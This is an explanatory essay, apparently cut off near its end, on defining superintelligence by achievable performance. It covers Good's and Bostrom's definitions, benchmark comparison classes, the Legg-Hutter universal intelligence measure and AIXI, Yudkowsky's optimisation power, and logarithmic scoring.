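# Defining Superintelligence by What It Can Achieve Rather Than by How It Works

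## What a definition of superintelligence has to specify

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means an intellect far more capable than humans at nearly everything that takes thought. No such machine exists yet, but forecasters predict when one will arrive and legislators have begun to draft rules for it, so the wording of the definition now matters outside philosophy.

There are two kinds of proposed definition. A performance definition classifies a system by the results it can produce, regardless of how it produces them. A structural definition requires particular parts, mechanisms or inner processes, such as a design like the brain's or a program that rewrites itself. The best-known definitions are performance definitions, and they go back about sixty years.

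The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) traces the idea of superintelligence to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might do so more intelligently than people, and to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. Later writers tend to repeat the definition from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Erler and Müller's *AI as IA* (2025) quotes as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...".

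### Results and methods

In AI research, an agent is whatever chooses actions. Its environment is everything that responds to those actions, and its goal is the outcome it acts to bring about. A system's architecture is how its parts are arranged and how they process information.

When a piano tuner works in a concert hall, the tuner is the agent, the piano and the damp air of the hall are the environment, and the goal is an instrument in tune. The hall can use a performance definition of a good tuner, judging tuners by playing the piano afterwards. A guild might instead use a structural definition and admit only people who tune by ear. A deaf tuner with a good electronic meter would meet the hall's definition but not the guild's, while a guild member having a bad day would meet only the guild's.

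Good and Bostrom both define superintelligence by what it can achieve rather than by how it works. Good did so even though he had strong expectations about what would be inside the machine. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", with enormous numbers of parts working at once, and much of his paper is a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning. He left all of this out of his definition. He conceded that a machine with reliable components might not need so many parts working in parallel, and he declined to guess at the principles of later machines because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

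Bostrom explicitly left the design open. His 1998 paper allows a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and his *FAQ* (1998), a mailing-list post from that August, adds a human brain with extra circuitry. Both also leave open whether a superintelligence is conscious. One reason not to specify a design is that we don't know which will work. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates the book, judged that imitating biology was the surer route because the brain is the only system already known to have general intelligence. But he thought that some "unnatural or hybrid approach" might arrive sooner. A definition that required a brain-like design would exclude such a machine even if it outperformed everyone.

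Bostrom's 2014 book gives a different reason for leaving consciousness out of the definition. Its subject was "the causal antecedents and consequences of superintelligence", so Bostrom could set aside the metaphysics of mind. If a machine can out-plan every general staff on Earth, the military consequences are much the same whether or not it feels anything. Bostrom acknowledged that consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions. The definition does not settle whether a superintelligence can suffer.

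The word "intellect" in Bostrom's 1998 definition suggests a requirement about structure. Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, partly because they "are not intellects", which looks like a claim about what kind of thing they are. He also argued that they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The performance argument seems to be the one that excludes them, since a network of computers is also a collective and Bostrom allows that one could be a superintelligence.

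### Four slots

Each of these definitions needs to specify which tasks count, whom the machine has to beat, by what margin, and with what time, money and tools. Good and Bostrom covered each of these in a word or two, or left it out. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, specifies all four fairly concretely, and its definition is much stricter.

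| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Margin | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever | "Far" | Unstated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Unstated |
| Bostrom, 2014, as Erler and Müller quote it | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | "Greatly" | Unstated |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts | Reliably better, and perhaps ten or more times faster | The experts get ten years and the technology of 2010 |

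The tasks included in a definition of superintelligence determine which arguments it supports. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". This inference requires the definition to include machine design, because otherwise a machine could meet the definition without being able to build a successor.

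Bostrom's "domains of interest" comes with no list, so people can argue afterwards about which domains count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of claims about human-level AI, objects that a claimant can widen or narrow the task set once the results are in: "Performance on a task set is only as general as the task set". The results may still be true, but somebody has to write the tasks down beforehand. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to do this for human-level AI with a large collection of tasks that each test a specific cognitive ability, deliberately leaving out motor skills and specialised economic know-how. Nobody could write out such a list for virtually all domains. Genewein and colleagues instead use the Legg-Hutter score, a formal average of an agent's success over every task that a computer could pose, but only as a guide to the concept and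 not as a test they could run.

A definition of superintelligence has to specify which humans the system is compared with, because the choice greatly affects how capable the system must be. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. For Genewein and colleagues, that person is the median human. *A Definition of AGI* uses well-educated individuals and expressly excludes their combined knowledge. Good's "any man however clever" comes close to combining people's abilities, since the machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy, which no human has ever done. A machine that only equalled the experts in every field would also be unlike any person, and Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably be a superintelligence of a sort, somewhere between their AGI and their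 ASI.

Whether a system is superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia that did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, the model was better at this task than 99% of humanity. It was also better than about 75% of radiologists, though a sample of four is thin evidence for that figure.

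A definition of superintelligence has to specify how much better than people a system must be, and definitions usually state this margin with an adverb such as "far" or "greatly". Chess is one of the few activities where the margin can be a number, because players have ratings that predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives ratings of about 2850 for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 2837 for the best human player and 3700 for the best current programs. By the formula, Deep Blue would take about 52% of the points against the best human, and one of the best current programs would take more than 99%. The comparison is rough because engines and people mostly play in separate pools. Both machines are better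 than any human player, but only the current program is "far" or "greatly" better, and outside games hardly any field has a scale on which to draw that distinction.

The early definitions don't specify the conditions of the comparison, although Bostrom's remark about real-time conversation implies a time limit. Good pictured his machine with a large electronic computer "at its beck and call" and a multimillion-dollar information store, but his definition doesn't specify whether the clever man gets them too. Money matters as much as tools. OpenAI's model o3, once the industry's leader, scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles where the average paid online worker gets about 64%. According to *Superhuman isn't well specified*, it did this by attempting each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person charges about $5. With no limit on cost, o3 beat the average worker,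 but at the worker's price it did not come close. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year since 2023. At that rate, the six-hundredfold price gap would close in three to four years without any gain in ability.

The DeepMind definition also limits the people in the comparison to 2010 technology. People get better results with better technology, so without a fixed date the human standard would rise over time. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, which they could not do in ten years with 2010 technology.

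### Why a chess program does not qualify

Deep Blue's successors play chess far better than the best human under ordinary match conditions, but they fail every definition in the table because chess is the only task they can do. Bostrom reserves the label "domain-specific" for such systems. Erler and Müller give Deep Blue as an example, along with Google's AlphaZero, which is a little less narrow because it plays chess, Go and shogi. Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for the same reason. Current general-purpose models are a harder case because they already exceed people in many respects, but in the DeepMind report's terms they are not yet general enough.

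Good thought a chess machine might occasionally beat a grandmaster by springing an opening trap from its memory, and he called this a "hollow victory". That sounds like an objection to the machine's method, but his remedy was to change the test. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 starting positions and makes memorised openings useless. Widening the set of tasks let him rule out a method that looked like cheating without examining how the machine worked.

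### Degrees and ceilings

"Better than humans" also has degrees. Writers on AI safety often sort performance within a single domain into five grades:

- Subhuman: worse than most people.
- Par-human: roughly as good as most people, with some strong spots and some weak ones.
- Weakly superhuman: usually better than everyone, and always better than most.
- Strongly superhuman: better than everyone by a wide margin.
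- Optimal: as good as performance can possibly get.

Computer chess has passed through most of these levels. *Relative ability*, a LessWrong reference article that uses a slightly longer scale, reports that programs in 1966 could do nothing a master could not, that a home computer in 1991 was roughly level with a strong amateur, and that by 2006 programs always won. By about 2016, chess programs were close to a further threshold that the article calls "efficient", where human advice no longer improves the machine's play. Genewein and colleagues considered extending that test to everything, so that a system would count as ASI once adding a large group of people to it made practically no difference. They decided against it, partly because it could be a much harder standard to meet.

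Even so, chess programs are not optimal. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the leading program, Stockfish, a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but cannot use them. A person sees at once that the position is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until someone plays the moves out. Because somebody had to construct the position, it is better evidence that Stockfish is imperfect than that it is inefficient in ordinary games.

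Tic-tac-toe shows why the top grade, optimal performance, has to be separate from the grades below it. Two careful players always draw, and people learn to play perfectly after a little practice. Optimal play is therefore not superhuman, and no superintelligence can beat a child who has learned the game. This means that no system could meet a requirement to surpass humans in every domain, taken literally. A sensible definition would require a system to be strongly superhuman where humans can be outperformed, and optimal where they can't.

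How far a system can surpass people at a task depends on what the task includes. Nobody can improve on a correct sum, but if speed counts, a computer does arithmetic billions of times better than a person. An agent determined to win a game of tic-tac-toe played in person could distract the opponent or tamper with the board, so its environment is much larger than nine squares. People are also poor judges of how far they are from the best possible performance. *Relative ability* reports that Go masters had thought themselves one or two stones of handicap short of perfect play, but raised their estimate to three or four after encountering DeepMind's program AlphaGo.

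Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any intellect: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, problems that grow too hard for any computer as they get larger, and questions that no program can answer in general, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. Experiments on economies or living organisms also can't be sped up unless someone can simulate them accurately. A system subject to these limits could still be very capable. Bostrom estimated in 2009 that an artificial neuron could run a million times faster than a biological one without breaking any law of physics. Many of the mathematical limits concern worst cases, where a good approximation is often easy to compute. Genewein and colleagues say that their list does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

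## Measuring intelligence by goals achieved

Chess ratings turn "far better" into a number, but only for chess. A definition that compares machines with people across nearly every field needs a more general measure of how well a system achieves goals, regardless of how it works inside. There are three well-known attempts. One averages an agent's success over every task that a computer could pose. Another measures how unlikely it is that chance alone would have produced a result as good. The most recent divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it.

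### Averaging over every computable task

The AI researcher Shane Legg collected 71 definitions of intelligence. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists were "mere black boxes containing human parts", which makes them little help for measuring a machine's intelligence. He preferred the definitions from AI researchers. One of these, by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, measures intelligence by how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

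Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned that phrase into an equation. In their set-up, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

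The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard qualifies.
- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
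- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Random environments can belong to it. No program can predict a fair coin, but a program can easily calculate that heads has a probability of one half.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, counting from its first move.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long string with no pattern has high complexity.
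- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter capped total reward so that they would not have to choose how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by about 90 points to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter considered discounting them at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate limits how far ahead an agent benefits from planning, and for every such limit some task requires planning further ahead. So they required each environment to give at most 1 in total reward, and the environment itself determines how much an early reward is worth compared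 with a late one.

The environment also determines the goal, much as an experimenter tests a rat by rewarding it with food. The score therefore measures how well an agent achieves the goals it is given, although people often describe intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own goals. A brilliant agent that pursued something other than the reward would score badly. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that a more accurate model would put it in a separate goal system. They couldn't let the agent control its own reward, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum, which they compared to a person taking drugs.

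### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong. An agent that bets on simple patterns should do well on average, and the weights raise its score for doing so.

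Here is a toy case with only three environments and two agents.

| Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | A's contribution | Agent B's reward | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2250 | 0.6 | 0.1500 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.9 | 0.0563 |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.9 | 0.0141 |
| **Total** | | | **0.239** | | **0.220** |

B outperforms A in two of the three environments, and its unweighted average is 0.8 against A's 0.4. A still ranks higher because the simplest environment has four times the weight of the next and sixteen times that of the last. B would have to raise its reward in the simplest environment from 0.6 to 0.675 to match A's score.

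Specialists score low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it gives more weight to simple environments. Deep Blue would collect nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, so it adds very little to the total. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and usually repeats the best one. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

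Better learners score higher still. In one of Legg and Hutter's test environments, a playground slide, an agent earns a small reward each turn it rests at the bottom. If it climbs, it earns nothing that turn, but on the next turn it slides down and earns more than five times what it would have earned by resting for both turns. The crude learner mostly stays at the bottom, while an agent that plans two turns ahead climbs.

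The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how hard it is, so the score doesn't directly measure how hard a problem an agent can solve. A very complex environment could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A single environment of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If describing a national economy takes millions of bits, then two agents that do equally well on everything simple could differ hugely in how well they manage an economy and still have scores that agree to thousands of decimal places. This is a serious drawback for a definition of superintelligence, since the interesting differences between very capable systems may lie in complicated tasks.

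*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way. The number-sequence example shows that people who write intelligence tests value simple patterns, but not that most of the problems a machine will meet are simple.

### AIXI, the highest possible scorer

Suppose an agent knows that it is in one of the three toy environments but not which. If it takes the weights as its starting beliefs, it gives the simplest a probability of 76%, the middle one 19% and the most complex 5%. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted what it saw and lowers the rest. Then it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, does this with every computable environment at once. It doesn't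 need a separate instruction to explore, because trying something is worthwhile whenever the knowledge gained is likely to bring more reward later.

No agent can have a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI, partly because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built to fit AIXI's equations. The score is an average across environments, so another agent may do better in a particular one, just as a player who always guesses two heads will beat everyone when the coins are weighted that way. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure, not with a trained model. A specialised method might beat AIXI on a given set of benchmarks, but if both have had the same training data, AIXI must eventually come out ahead as the set grows broader.

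Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and even if one could, going through all possible futures would be infeasible. Existing programs approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each further improvement. AIXI also has a conceptual gap. It considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it. A 2025 extension of the theory, which Genewein and colleagues cite, allows for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

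The scale therefore has a top, but nobody knows where humans fall on it. Legg and Hutter expected humans to do well in extremely simple environments. They could not say how humans would do in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already score higher than a person. If superintelligence were defined by this score, "superhuman" would mean scoring above an unknown number. Genewein and colleagues require ASI to score well above human-level AI, but they don't give either score.

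### Objections to the score

The most obvious objection is that a measure is useless if nobody can calculate it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that a good definition must come with a clear way to measure progress, and they quote Legg and Hutter's admission that a working test would need more research. Legg and Hutter answer the objection by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. No one can check for every kind, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If those tests were the definition, a sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random even if it had an obvious pattern. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the ideal definition and improve the tests.

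The tests are feasible, at least on a small scale. A tester could generate programs at random, treat each as an environment, and weight the agent's results by program length. To avoid the problem of calculating complexity, the tester could use a related measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. The C-Test, which predates the Legg-Hutter score, uses such a measure. Its questions are letter sequences of calculated complexity, such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m, and its designers have given it to people with sensible results. But the agent only fills in missing letters, at the end of a sequence or inside it, and never acts on an environment.

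*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. Anyone can calculate the resulting score, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, and those choices determine the result. If the three toy environments had equal weights, for example, B would score twice as much as A.

A deeper problem is that complexity, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language, or more formally on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program. This usually matters little for Kolmogorov complexity. Any reference machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes complexities by at most a constant number of bits. But the score uses complexity as an exponent, so a translation program of only 10 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to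 1,024.

Much smaller changes are enough in the toy case. Suppose that on another machine the first environment takes 4 bits to describe and the second takes 2, with the third unchanged. A's total falls to 0.108 and B's rises to 0.277. Although neither agent has changed, B is now more than twice as intelligent as A by this measure.

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the score depends on the choice of reference machine. They said that the ranking of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to the choice among natural machines, and they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, which would do well in a wide range of environments. They also suggested allowing only very simple reference machines, but conceded that no elegant solution existed. Hutter later became more pessimistic. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove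 that the score is "entirely subjective" and describe choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically. They still think that AIXI may serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a chosen machine. The effect might be minor among machines that a sensible person would pick, but it isn't minor across all possible machines, so the score alone doesn't provide an objective ranking.

The third objection is that success on all computable tasks is impossible, based on the "No Free Lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, no method does better on average than any other. For example, a forecaster might try to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. For every string that continues with a 1, there is another that is identical up to that point but continues with a 0. Averaged over all of them, even a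 careful forecaster is right half the time, the same as a coin toss. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, rate the Legg-Hutter definition "Not Feasible" on these grounds. They also argue that an agent that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has next to nothing for each.

Legg and Hutter had already answered the objection based on the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem applies when all problems have equal weight, but their score gives simpler problems more weight. When simple strings count for more, a forecaster who expects simple patterns to continue scores better than one who guesses by coin flip.

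The argument from limited resources is better, but it assumes that each task needs its own share of the effort. One skill often serves many tasks, and someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for each book. Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that a system designed only to fold proteins will probably beat one that must also fold laundry. That is a reason not to expect one machine to be the best at everything, but the score can still rank machines that all fall far short of the maximum. They also object that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over the capacity to adapt. This seems mistaken, because the score includes rewards from the agent's first move in an environment that nobody has described to it, so an agent that learns slowly scores lower.

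One could also drop the requirement to cover "all computable tasks". Goldfeder and colleagues do this by proposing a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn tasks outside the human range if they are useful, though they don't define "useful". Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the score to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit removes every other task and invalidates many of the theorems about AIXI. A softer version keeps all the tasks but gives the interesting ones more weight, which amounts to choosing a different reference machine. The freedom to choose that machine makes the score subjective, but it also lets people fit the score to the tasks they care about.

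The choice again affects whether A or B scores higher. If the simplest toy environment is excluded because it is of no human interest, B scores five times as much as A.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied differently to LeCun's side. As Goldfeder and colleagues report it, he accused them of confusing universal intelligence, which means doing well in all computable environments, with general intelligence, which means being able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains have general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time, memory and data, so in practice people can handle only a tiny part of what is computable. Both claims could be true, since Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without those limits. Defining superintelligence by comparing machines with people on human tasks doesn't require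 resolving this disagreement.

### How unlikely a result would be by chance

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a result and asks how small a target the agent hit. His measure needs a list of possible outcomes and the agent's order of preference among them. Count the outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it got, and divide by the total. The optimisation power is the number of times that one would have to halve the full set to get down to that share:

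optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

A lock with ten switches, each of which can be up or down, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. If only one setting opens the lock, someone who wants it open and finds the right setting has shown 10 bits of optimisation power. If two settings worked, finding either would show 9 bits. Twenty bits corresponds to hitting a target that makes up about one in a million of the possibilities.

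Repeated trials are needed to distinguish skill from luck, because anyone flipping the switches at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring 10 bits. The stakes also don't affect the score. Setting a two-position switch correctly counts as one bit, even if that switch decides whether the world survives.

The number of bits depends on how one lists the possible outcomes. Opening the lock takes 10 bits if the outcomes are its switch settings, but only 1 bit if the two outcomes are open and shut. To avoid this, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post, weights each outcome by how likely it would be if the agent did nothing or did something routine. Ten bits then means that a result this good had a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening without the agent's efforts.

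That moves the difficulty to the choice of default. Opening the lock is still worth 10 bits if the default is that somebody sets the switches at random, but if the default is that nobody touches it, the lock would almost certainly have stayed shut, and opening it is worth an enormous number of bits. A reader of the post argued in the comments that finding the right default "is the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so it is worth more bits in the desert, but calculating how many more requires already knowing how hard it is in each place. Another reader defended the measure, arguing that it is supposed to capture how surprised an observer would be if no agent were at work, so it has to depend on what the observer believes. This describes the measure fairly, but it means that two observers with different beliefs can assign different amounts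 of power to the same agent.

The choice of default could be useful in defining superintelligence. Yudkowsky remarks that people tend to ignore solutions that seem obvious to them, even when a chimpanzee could never find them, because they measure from a human starting point. One could do the same deliberately by using the results of human expert teams as the default. Ten bits would then mean that only about one team in a thousand did as well as the machine. The comparison class, meaning the people the machine is measured against, would be built into the number.

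One gap is that the measure uses only the order of preference. With three outcomes, reaching the second-best one scores the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for the sizes of these differences but doesn't find a satisfactory way. One version measured everything relative to the worst possible outcome, so adding an imaginary catastrophe with no chance of happening could make anyone's score arbitrarily low.

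Readers of Yudkowsky's original post objected that the measure doesn't account for how many attempts the agent made, and that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky agreed that raw bits in one field are not intelligence. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "efficient" means relative to the resources used. He also accepted that nobody can calculate the measure for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

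### Reading a goal off behaviour

Optimisation power depends on what the agent wants, which a machine may not reveal. Yudkowsky gives the example of flipping a coin 30 times. The resulting string of heads and tails will look random, but any particular string had only about a one in a billion chance of coming up. If some mind wanted exactly that string, it has shown 30 bits of optimisation power. An observer who chooses the goal afterwards could therefore credit any outcome to a powerful mind.

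His answer is that a supposed goal must help an observer make good predictions. The observer uses some of the evidence to work out what the agent wants and some to estimate how capable it is, and then predicts what will happen next. The gain in accuracy has to be large enough to justify the extra assumptions. "Something wanted this string" fails this test because stating the goal takes as long as writing out the string, and doing so doesn't help predict the next 30 flips.

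There must also be no simpler explanation. If a coin always lands heads, there is no reason to say that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" predicts the result just as well. It becomes useful to describe something as having a goal when an observer can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there. A dog that finds its way home from a different street each day, even when a road is closed, is a good candidate. Its owner can safely predict that it will be home at dinner time, though nobody can predict its route.

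An observer who uses the number of bits to judge whether an agent is at work has to ask how likely the result would be with an agent as well as without one. One comment on Yudkowsky's post describes a case in which any agent able to affect the result would have shown at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence that no agent was involved, even though the chance of doing so well without one was only 1 in 1,024.

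This makes a goal partly a feature of the observer's best description of a system. Yudkowsky accepts that, and notes that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people as it would predict a machine, without mentioning what they want. The method suits a performance definition because it doesn't require finding a goal written down inside the system. But it works best when an agent is consistent and there is plenty of behaviour to observe.

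### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster running in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside. They are all engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion, which a rock does not do. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent. They divide that work into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about one outcome instead of another).

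Prediction is the easier of the two to score. Suppose a trainer asks a machine how likely various outcomes are, and rewards it according to the number it gave to the outcome that happened. The machine will soon give enormous numbers to everything, so the trainer requires the numbers to add up to 100%. The machine then puts 100% on the outcome it rates most likely. If it assigns an 80% chance to the sky being blue, answering "100% blue" earns an average of 0.8, while answering "80% blue, 20% not" earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the rule rewards overconfidence. (The supplement gives 0.64 because it leaves out the second term, but the conclusion is the same.)

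The remedy is to score the logarithm of the probability that the machine gave to the truth. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithms of smaller numbers are negative, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and everything else falls below it. Using logarithms to base 2, a machine that believes there is an 80% chance of blue can expect these average scores:

| Stated chance of blue | Expected score |
|---|---|
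| 70% | −0.759 |
| 80% | −0.722 |
| 90% | −0.786 |
| 100% | Minus infinity |

If the machine believes an event has probability *p* and states *q*, its expected score is now *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log (1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the machine does best by stating its true belief, whatever that belief is. If it claims certainty, its expected score is negative infinity, because it has given zero probability to something that happens one time in five.

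Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because splitting a question into parts doesn't change the forecaster's total score. Suppose the forecast is an 80% chance of a blue sky and, if it is blue, a 90% chance of dry ground. The chance of both is 72%. If both happen, scoring "blue and dry" as one question gives log 0.72, and scoring it as two questions gives log 0.8 + log 0.9, which is the same number.

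Developers train language models with this rule, scoring them by the probability they gave to each next piece of text. Genewein and colleagues argue that a predictor that minimises its logarithmic loss over an enormous range of data can be seen as a limited approximation of the ideal predictor inside AIXI. Approximating the rest of AIXI would mean adding planning, and they say how far current AI agents do this is an open question.

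Steering has no equivalent rule, because it can be judged only against a destination, and the destination could be anything. Optimisation power can score steering once the goal is fixed, though all the difficulties about defaults remain. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a reason for treating the two kinds of work separately. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved, roughly, that an agent pursuing some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome.

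They illustrate the waste with Aesop's fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they were probably sour. The fox's failure at steering, in not getting the grapes, has corrupted its prediction of how they taste. If a rabbit later offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing and the fox refuses, then either the fox wasted energy jumping for them or it is now turning down a good trade.

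The theorem describes how an efficient agent behaves and doesn't require it to have one part that holds beliefs and another that holds desires. Yudkowsky and Soares expect real AI systems to have no such clean division, because predicting well takes steering. A physicist who wants to predict how a new material behaves has to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and go and get them. A machine built only to make forecasts would have to do similar things to make very good ones.

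## Comparing machines and people on equal resources

A physicist who can afford stronger magnets may learn more about a new material than a cleverer physicist who can't. Neither the Legg-Hutter score nor optimisation power accounts for the resources used to get a result, so a less intelligent agent with more resources can score higher on either measure. Natural selection is an extreme case. It produced eyes and brains that no engineer can yet match, but Yudkowsky points out in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that it had 3.85 billion years and room for about 10⁴⁴ experiments. He thinks human engineers with the same opportunities would make far better products.

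The obvious remedy is an equal-resource comparison, which gives both sides the same amount of a stated resource, such as time, money or tools. Several writers first tried a shortcut, dividing the result by the resources.

### Results divided by resources

The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by making the best use of "limited resources", including time. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition was "efficient cross-domain optimization", which could be roughly calculated by dividing the optimisation power an agent shows across many fields by the resources it used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation he co-founded, adopted this as its working definition in 2013. According to MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, if two agents can shape the world to their preferences equally well but one needs far more resources, the other seems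 to be acting more intelligently. MIRI admitted that the definition was imprecise, but noted that engineers had made good progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on exactly what counts as one.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already written a more exact version in 2010, which he restates in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). It adapts the Legg-Hutter score:

efficiency-weighted score = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × V × η(Q) ÷ Q

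The sum covers every combination of environment, goal, time-span and amount of resources. The symbols mean the following:

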